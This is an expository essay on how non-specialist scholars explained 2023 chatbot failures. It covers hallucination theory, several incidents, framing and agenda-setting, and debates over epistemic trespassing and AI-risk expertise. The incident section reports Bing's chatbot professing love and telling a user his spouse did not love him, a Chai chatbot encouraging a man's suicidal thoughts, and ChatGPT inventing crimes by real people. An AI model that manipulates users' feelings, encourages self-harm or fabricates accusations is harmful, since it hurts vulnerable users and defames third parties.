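# How Non-Specialist Experts Explained Chatbot Failures in 2023, and What Policy Made of It

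## Chatbot failures in 2023 and the terms of the debate

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI, an American company, released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and by February 2023 Microsoft and Google had announced rivals. Each runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text. Over the following months these products failed in public, sometimes comically and once in connection with a death. Psychologists, philosophers, linguists and historians who had never built such a system did much of the explaining. Many of them saw deception as the danger, since chatbots could present false statements as fact, or pass for people and play on users' feelings. Others feared that people could lose control of AI altogether.

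People still disagree about whether the first worry pushed the second aside and whether either changed what governments did. To follow the disagreement, readers need some knowledge of how the programs work, what went wrong in 2023, and two terms from the study of news and politics.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the end and runs the computation again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The software also picks a date after "Her dentist's birthday is", even though the probability is spread over hundreds of dates.

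The probabilities come from training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes pre-training as the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of existing text. The model picks up broad knowledge up to a fixed cutoff date, along with the text's errors and biases. Fine-tuning follows, typically using people's ratings of sample answers, and makes the model more helpful and better at following instructions. It also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Engineers write neither the answers nor the rules for finding them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

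This procedure does not check facts. Some chatbots add a web search, but the search results become more text for the model to continue. The plausible falsehoods that result are commonly called "hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true, so the obvious explanation, bad training data, is incomplete.

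Their proof compares two tasks. One is sorting: given a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, label each one valid or invalid. The other is generating statements that are valid. Any language model can double as a sorter, because one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore also generate badly, and the theorem says by how much:

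generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, which pre-training tends to make small. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, sorting right dates from wrong ones is a coin toss, so the sorting error is near one half. Leaving aside replies such as "I don't know", there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny. Twice the sorting error is about one, so when δ is also small, nearly every such birthday that the model produces will be wrong.

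A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss capital cities, which appear often. The theorem concerns models fresh from pre-training, so it cannot by itself explain how a finished product behaves. But it suggests that errors are likely in one-off details about particular people, documents and dates, and most of the famous errors of 2023 were of that sort.

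Fine-tuning removes only some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the rest on how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, this scoring put OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

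*Why language models hallucinate*, from OpenAI, where several of these researchers worked, argued that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Progress has been uneven, however. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five fairly recent models on programming requests and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. In an earlier study, the rate for the best model of 2024 was 3.59%. Abstention also had a drawback, since GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures describe widely used products better than the most capable ones.

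According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Anthropic's researchers also looked inside Claude and found a default circuit for declining to answer, which a familiar subject switches off. If Claude recognizes a name but lacks the details, the circuit stays off and Claude invents an answer. The researchers studied only their own company's models, two years after the incidents below, and nobody has shown that the same thing happened in ChatGPT. But this mechanism would fit with false stories about people whose names had been in the news.

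### Six incidents that commentators kept citing

**Bard and the telescope.** In early February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with an animation in which a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of planets outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took them, according to *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots* (The Conversation). Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (The EastAfrican, 2023) attributed the loss to both the error and a disappointing company event.

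**Bing's "Sydney".** Microsoft had rebuilt its Bing search engine around OpenAI's technology that same week. On 16 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described a long exchange with the chatbot in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot, which sometimes used its development code name, Sydney, produced declarations of love. Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could draw out a style "we didn't intend" (quoted in Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing*, 2023), and it soon capped the length of conversations.

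Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, received a ChatGPT answer from a fellow lawyer around the start of April 2023. It accused Turley of sexually harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska and cited a March 2018 Washington Post article. Turley (2023) wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that there was no such article, trip or accusation. When the Post looked into the story, Bing repeated it.

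The wording of the request probably mattered. As Turley reproduces it, the lawyer, Eugene Volokh, asked whether harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools and asked for at least five examples with newspaper quotations. A program built to continue text plausibly will tend to supply five examples whether or not they are real.

On 5 April 2023, Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, might sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated false claims that he had served prison time for bribery. Hood had been the whistleblower in that scandal (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2024). He dropped the case before any court ruled, and told The Courier that cost was a huge factor (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*).

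In late March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man in his thirties, deeply anxious about the climate, had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with "Eliza", a chatbot from Chai Research. His widow blamed the chatbot, and the chat logs La Libre reviewed contained replies encouraging his suicidal thoughts, according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023). Belga News Agency reported in *'We will live as one in heaven'* that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the case a grave precedent.

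The public evidence that the chatbot caused the death is his widow's firm belief and those logs, which one newspaper read. Some coverage also named the wrong product. The Brussels Times ran the headline *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, although the article correctly identified the underlying model as GPT-J, an open-source system from a different developer.

**Mata v. Avianca.** Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart, and his lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party to the suit. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for acting in bad faith and ordered them to notify the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions (Castel, 2023, *Mata v. Avianca*; Merken, 2023, *New York lawyers sanctioned for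 using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief*).

Journalists soon began to tell these stories together. A press review in the Columbia Journalism Review set Turley's case next to a different chatbot's praise for Hitler, as though both were examples of one problem. The same technology produced both the answer that named the wrong telescope and the chatbot's declaration of love, but it is far from obvious that these failures are the same problem.

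### Framing: one incident and three laws

The standard definition of framing comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. People use frames to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four. In Entman's example, American news coverage that used the Cold War frame presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended supporting the other side.

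Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman draws on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the first option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. Entman warns, however, that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, and the same caution applies to everything scholars told the public in 2023.

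The Bing episode shows what is at stake, because it offered material for several frames at once. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had confidently given testers the year as 2022, and that its messages to Roose included the claim that Roose's spouse did not love him. The software developer Simon Willison collected other early failures, among them invented financial figures in a comparison of companies. From the same few days of news one can build three complete diagnoses:

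| | False output | Counterfeit person | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Wrong dates and invented figures in a search engine | Software that professes love as a person would | A product that behaves in ways its maker did not intend |
| Cause | Training that rewards plausible text | A first-person voice and a show of feeling | Training methods whose results developers cannot fully predict or inspect |
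| Judgement | Microsoft was careless with the truth | Microsoft let a machine toy with its users | Microsoft was reckless to release what it could not steer |
| Remedy | Liability for false statements | Disclosure, and limits on simulated affection | Testing before release, and a power to order withdrawal |

"Counterfeit person" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an AI system that passes for a human being. The first two diagnoses both identify deception as the danger, and together they are called the truth-focused framing in the following sections. The third is called the loss-of-control framing.

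A remedy designed for one kind of chatbot failure is hard to apply to another. A law on false statements would have done little for Roose, because the chatbot's declaration of love was not a factual claim about anyone, and its remark about his marriage reached only him, and he was in a good position to judge it. An American court later rejected a defamation claim in a comparable case, Walters v. OpenAI. ChatGPT had made a false statement to one person, who knew of the program's limitations and worked out that the statement was wrong. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the result hard to dispute under current US law.

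A duty only to disclose would not have helped either, since Roose knew that Bing was software. The law would have to restrict the design itself to cover this case, for instance by forbidding a program to simulate love. Mandatory testing might have caught the behaviour, but only if the testers had kept talking past the point at which Microsoft said the trouble began. And a regulator is unlikely to pull a search engine from the market because it gets the year wrong. So a legislator who accepts one of the three diagnoses has in effect chosen a bill, and that bill would not address most of the other two complaints.

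### Agenda-setting: which problems get attention

Agenda-setting, unlike framing, concerns whether people pay attention to a problem rather than how they understand it. The idea goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign which issues concerned them most. The answers closely matched the previous month's news coverage. *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, a later review by McCombs, reports that more than 300 studies had followed and that most comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's gave correlations of +0.50 or better.

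A correlation of that kind doesn't show whether the news influences the public or the public influences the news, although experiments and repeated surveys of the same people support some influence from the news. That influence has limits, as saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not turn Americans against the president's performance in office. McCombs finds the strongest effects among people who consider a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. For newspapers, the correlation was +0.68 in that group, against +0.29 among people with little need for guidance. Chatbots were new to almost everyone in early 2023, so much of the public would seem to belong in the first group, though that is an inference from studies of elections.

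In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) distinguish the media agenda (what the news covers), the public agenda (what people name as important in polls) and the policy agenda (the problems to which officials, and the people who work closely with them, are giving serious attention at a given time). Bing's declarations of love were on the media agenda within days. To show that they had reached the public agenda, one would want polls in which people name AI as a problem, and for the policy agenda one would look to hearings, drafts and bills. A topic can get heavy news coverage and never reach the policy agenda. Most of the research that Weaver and colleagues review examines how topics move from the news to the public, with little on how they reach officials.

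The way news stories frame an issue can make the public consider it more important. In Texas, the share of poll respondents who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, even though crime was falling. Public concern correlated with the amount of crime coverage (+0.70), and slightly more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+0.78). If coverage of AI has the same effect, a vivid story about one professor or one mayor could raise attention to AI in general, including dangers the story doesn't mention. It could equally take attention away from those dangers, because news outlets have room for only a few aspects of any subject.

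### A calendar of 2023

- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **31 March:** Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT. The service returns on 28 April.
- **1 May:** The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has left Google and wants to speak freely about AI's dangers.
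- **16 May:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **14 June:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act.
- **18 July:** The United Nations Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
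- **21 July:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **13 September:** The US Senate holds the first of its closed-door AI Insight Forums.
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November:** The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union sign a joint declaration.

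## Who counts as a non-specialist expert

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all warned the public about AI. Hinton had helped invent the technology and Altman ran a company that sold it, but Harari had done neither. A newspaper can call all three experts, so a study of outsiders like Harari needs a narrower term.

A non-specialist expert is someone who speaks publicly about AI and has recognised scholarly standing in a field other than the building or technical study of AI systems. The definition does not depend on how much they know about AI or whether they are right.

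Lay commentators lack the scholarly standing. Kevin Roose, whose exchange with Bing became famous, is a journalist and does not count, however well he knows the industry. AI researchers have the standing, but in the excluded field. An industry witness is anyone who speaks for a company with a stake in the outcome, whether an engineer, a lawyer or the chief executive. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people in the AI industry with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. Experts can also have interests other than money. Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi (2023), in *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*, mention popularity and reputation as reasons for experts to exaggerate what chatbots can do, and critics of chatbots presumably want those things too.

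### Knowing a field without working in it

Sociologists have long asked how much an outsider can know about a science. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from the experience of sociologists who study scientists at work. These researchers begin with no expertise. With effort they reach interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. Few ever reach contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the science itself. Collins became the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a book review in *American Scientist*, he learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

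*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's later book, lists three weaker kinds of knowledge below these levels. "Beer-mat knowledge" is knowing a bare fact, such as how a bishop moves, which does not make anyone a chess player. Popular understanding goes deeper but suits only settled science. Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's own literature, but a reader who has only that may not know which papers specialists consider important. A history professor who has read many AI papers may have no more expertise in AI than a diligent journalist.

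For technical decisions, Collins and Evans put scientists who speak outside their specialism in the same group as the general public. But they judge expertise by experience rather than certificates. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists ignored the local sheep farmers, who had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. Collins and Evans count those farmers as contributory experts. The definition above would exclude them because they lack scholarly standing, and it would also exclude a schoolteacher who had watched a class use ChatGPT for a term. That is a real drawback, but newspapers and parliaments more often consulted professors about chatbots in 2023. One of the two sociologists had himself been such a professor, having joined the controversy over AI years earlier.

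### Five hard cases

Harari fits the definition most easily because he is a historian with no record of machine learning research. In 2024, however, he joined Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and others in writing an article for the journal Science on managing extreme risks from AI. That suggests some interaction with specialists, though not that he can do their work.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also counts as a non-specialist expert, though how far he was from his own field depends on the question. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether a machine that talks like a person should count as a person, and Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines appeared in Mind, a philosophy journal. But Dennett had no special authority on how a particular language model arrives at its answers.

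Max Tegmark, a professor of physics, initiated the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI training (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). He is an outsider by home field, but his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has also published research on machine learning, so he has at least some contributory expertise.

Gary Marcus is harder to place, but he only just counts as a non-specialist expert. He is a psychologist by training who founded a machine-learning company and became one of the best-known critics of language models. This background seems to fit what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which means knowing from work in one science what it takes to contribute to another. They apply the term to managers of large scientific projects. When Marcus testified to the Senate in May 2023, he spoke as a critic and not on a company's behalf,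 so his business background does not make him an industry witness.

Emily Bender is a specialist in what language models do with language, so she should not count as a non-specialist expert. She is a computational linguist, and her field includes the technical study of systems that process language. Her best-known paper on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, appeared at a computing conference. Bender criticizes the large AI companies and does not build their products, which may be why people take her for an outsider.

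### The trespassing objection

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, names a common complaint about scholars. He defines trespassers as thinkers who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassing isn't fraud, since, as *Pseudoexpertise* points out, an astrophysicist who remarks on philosophy is not claiming to be a philosopher.

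Applied to the chatbot debate, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To answer a question responsibly, a person needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.
2. Some of the evidence and skill that one needs to judge chatbots belongs to machine learning.
3. Psychologists, historians and philosophers mostly lack that evidence, that skill, or both.
4. They have no good reason to think that the gap is harmless in their case.
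5. So they should hold their views about chatbots with less confidence.

Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions outside their field, or make conditional claims such as "if the engineers are right about this, then that follows". But he thinks those who hold firm opinions should either learn the other field or confine themselves to narrower questions. Other philosophers want a broader or stricter principle. Ballantyne's applies to people who recognise that they are trespassing, whereas *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) calls for an account that also covers people who don't admit it. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) defends a stricter rule for courtrooms, under which expert witnesses must avoid trespassing altogether, even if they add a disclaimer.

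Ballantyne's argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, which he defends by considering three excuses trespassers might give. They might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from their own field already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He expects the third excuse to be among the most common, and psychologists have tested it. In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Historians with no training in American history did better than the students, but specialists in American history did better still. Skills seem to help less the further people move from their own field. In another experiment, people who solved a problem in one setting failed to solve it in another because they did not notice that the two problems, one about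 medicine and one about warfare, had the same structure.

Collins and Evans add a reason to distrust an outsider's confidence. Scientists at the centre of a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing the counter-arguments. People further away become certain sooner, since they learn about the dispute from colleagues, journals and the press, which all simplify it.

How far this criticism applies to the commentators of 2023 depends on the claim. Jonathan Turley did not need to understand machine learning to know that he had never taken students to Alaska, and any historian can check whether a cited article exists. The first excuse holds for claims like these, because machine learning has no evidence that bears on them. It does not hold for the claims that chatbots will always invent facts, cannot reason, or will one day escape human control, because these depend partly on how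 the systems work.

One reply is that the public argument was mostly about what chatbots would do to trust, politics and lonely people, and that social effects belong to no technical field. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives a similar example from the pandemic, in which someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields, and on his account an expert from any single field who answers one confidently is probably trespassing. Zhan and colleagues accordingly accuse machine-learning engineers of trespassing on the study of cognition when they attribute consciousness to a chatbot.

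The reply works against anyone who would leave the whole subject to engineers. Collins and Evans would agree with some of it, since they give everyone with a stake in a technology a political say, and they credit users of mass-market products, such as cars and personal computers, with some expertise. But historians and philosophers do not become experts on a question just because it belongs to no technical field. In March 2023 ChatGPT had been public for four months, so nobody had evidence of its long-run effects on democracy, and a historian could at best draw analogies with earlier inventions. Ballantyne suggests that people who must trespass into other fields should at least not do so alone, and Harari's article with Hinton and Bengio comes close to following that advice.

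Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* challenges Ballantyne on who draws the boundaries. Experts have an obvious motive to draw them narrowly. Collins and Evans observe that experts sometimes express disagreement with a rival by denying that the rival is an expert.

### How much AI researchers knew about safety

It is not obvious who the specialists on the dangers of AI are, although the trespassing objection assumes that there are some. Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety (research into keeping AI systems from causing serious harm), complains that people in these debates listen to psychologists and "professional atheists". He dismisses most AI researchers on similar grounds, comparing them to experts on cement, who do not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. If he is right, safety researchers are the only qualified judges, a conclusion that favors his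 own field. He also reports the opposing complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured the gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and analysed 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from machine learning. The share who had never heard of a safety idea, or had only heard of it, was:

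- 33% for the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people;
- 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal;
- 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

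According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section shows that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents could also have the idea without knowing the term, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Part of the gap may reflect ordinary specialisation, since 43% reported little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning. About one person in ten responded, and if people interested in safety were more likely to respond, the true gap is wider.

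Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism about AI risk. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research.

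Even so, specialists in building AI are not automatically specialists in its dangers. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence but testifies confidently about loss of control is open to the same objection as Harari.

### Who wrote about which risk in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues offer a rare count of which scholars warned about which dangers. They searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces from 1 January 2000 to 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three of the researchers, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves. They wrote a one-sentence summary of each article, gave it a label, chose a risk category and explained the choice.

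A risk counted only if it was part of the article's core argument. Short-term risk meant a concrete, current problem, such as police using facial recognition that was unreliable because of racial bias in its training data. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, as in an article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

Of the 74 articles, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 dealt with short-term risk and 11 with long-term risk. Academics wrote 31 articles, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while four came from industry and academia together. Academics on their own wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, and politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. After the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risk increased the most. The academic contributions break down as follows:

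| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Data science | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuroscience | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linguistics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
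| Media science | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Computer scientists wrote more than any other group, but none of them wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers account for 10 of the 14 entries in the long-term risk column.

These numbers are very small, however. One mathematician wrote all four of the long-term articles in the mathematics row. The long-term column includes no computer scientists, but its single data scientist could arguably count as a technical specialist. The table's entries add up to 53, although academics wrote or co-wrote only 35 articles, so the table probably counts authors rather than articles. In the separate breakdown by affiliation, the entries for politicians add up to 12, not the stated 14. Only one person appears to have coded each article, in which case nobody knows how often two readers would have agreed.

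One of the coders, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and a colleague coded those two. The study covers one country over more than two decades, and Bruinsma and colleagues suspect that computer scientists in the United States worry more about long-term risk.

This evidence is thin, but it doesn't fit the assumption that in 2023 outsiders talked about truth and insiders about control. The Swedish computer scientists did not write about control, and they did not necessarily write about truth either, because short-term risk includes biased policing and lost jobs as well as falsehood. The outsiders were divided. Without the computer and data scientists, the table has 16 entries for short-term risk and 13 for long-term risk, with social scientists on one side and most of the philosophers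 and mathematicians on the other.

Specialists elsewhere disagreed too. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, but the safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten, were much less likely to think so than the other academics and engineers. The best-known names do not fit the assumption either. Tegmark, a physicist, organised the most prominent appeal about control, and Bender, who studies language technology, was among the first to warn that a language model can produce fluent text with no meaning behind it.

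## The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth

During 2023, Emily Bender's complaint that chatbots produce fluent text with no meaning behind it grew into a wider accusation. Many useful tools make mistakes, but critics thought chatbots had a deeper fault, because nothing in the way they work seemed to favour a true sentence over an equally fluent false one. How serious this fault seems depends partly on what it is called. People used four words for it, and each suggests a different cause and remedy.

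### Error, hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

"Error" is the least committal term. In a 2025 paper, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech counted every invalid output as an error and treated hallucinations as one kind. Such errors have many causes. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Language models process text in fragments, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. A better model fixed that error, but it would not fix an error about a birthday missing from the training text, where the remedy is to look the date up or decline to answer.

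"Hallucination", the most common word for chatbot errors, comes from the study of perception. It suggests that the program normally sees the world correctly but occasionally sees something that isn't there, and that connecting it to a source of facts, such as a search engine or a database, would fix the problem. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, objected in 2024 that a chatbot perceives nothing and produces its false answers by the same process as its true ones. They also doubted the proposed fix. Connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics, had improved its answers only moderately, because the model could send the wrong question or misinterpret the reply. They were probably too pessimistic about this. The OpenAI researchers cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, although they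 add that tests which reward only right answers still encourage guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Some writers prefer "confabulation", the medical term for when patients with damaged memories fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it. The word implies that chatbots go wrong when they lack information, which suggests training them to recognise when they lack it. This fits some cases well. When the OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Hicks and colleagues reject this word as well. A patient who confabulates is trying to remember, but in their view ChatGPT is not trying to report anything, even when it gets the answer right.

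They choose the word "bullshit", which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined precisely in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false and that the bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts, but he does misrepresent what he is up to. A student who writes an essay on a book he has not opened may get several things right, but nobody should cite him. Correcting his mistakes one by one would not fix the problem. He would have to start caring about what the book says, or his readers would have to stop treating him as a source.

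### Who made the charge in 2023

The best-known attack, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), appeared in The New York Times on 8 March. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull was a director of AI at a technology company. They contrasted language models with a child, who learns grammar quickly from very little data. They held that real intelligence involves explaining things, which means working out what could and could not be the case as well as what is. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity.

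Chomsky and colleagues thought that machine learning stops at description and prediction. They said its programs learn languages that no human could learn as easily as real ones, and can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. They called the resulting defects "ineradicable". They suggested, for example, that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which does mean that John ate something. But they reported no test of the sentence, and present-day chatbots explain it correctly. People can also learn that the earth is flat, and some have. A system's ability to learn falsehoods does not show that training can never steer it towards truths.

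Bender's argument is about meaning. A language model is trained on words and their arrangement, without the things the words refer to. In her image of the parrot, the program stitches together sequences that tend to occur together. When the result is true, that is because the right strings happened to be in the training text. In August 2023 she concluded that the problem "isn't fixable" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). In the Macau Daily Times version of O'Brien's story, her reason was a mismatch between the technology and the uses people proposed for it. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, conceded in the same story that a program designed to predict the next word will get it wrong at some rate. Both expected errors to continue, but they differed over whether the rate could become tolerable.

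Gary Marcus was concerned less with what chatbots are than with how their falsehoods might affect public life. In a TechCrunch interview in May 2023, the week of his Senate testimony, he distinguished misinformation that bad actors produce on purpose from accidental misinformation, such as the false accusation against a law professor. He said that current AI threatened democracy but not humanity's existence. He wanted an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration to require trials before a company released a product to 100 million people. Many people who feared losing control of AI also wanted testing before release, although their reasons differed from his.

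Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane turned from the machine to the person reading its answers. Writing in Science in June 2023, they built their case on three findings from psychology:

- People form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers signal doubt with an "I think" or a pause, while chatbots answered everything fluently.
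- Repetition strengthens belief in a false statement, even when it contradicts what the person already knew.
- People ask questions when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer their curiosity fades, and later evidence counts for less.

People could therefore believe a chatbot's mistake more firmly than the same mistake from a hesitant friend, and they could keep passing it on after the developers had fixed the program. So Kidd and Birhane objected to companies that released a product first and relied on users to find its faults. They asked for independent audits that would measure how much users trusted a system as well as how often it was wrong, and they gave priority to research on children.

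Kidd and Birhane drew on research on people and older technologies, and did not measure how chatbots had affected anyone's beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand later did, and reported in the same journal in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That result supports Kidd and Birhane's view that chatbots can change minds, but counts against their suggestion that a belief, once fixed, is very hard to dislodge.

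### "ChatGPT is bullshit", premise by premise

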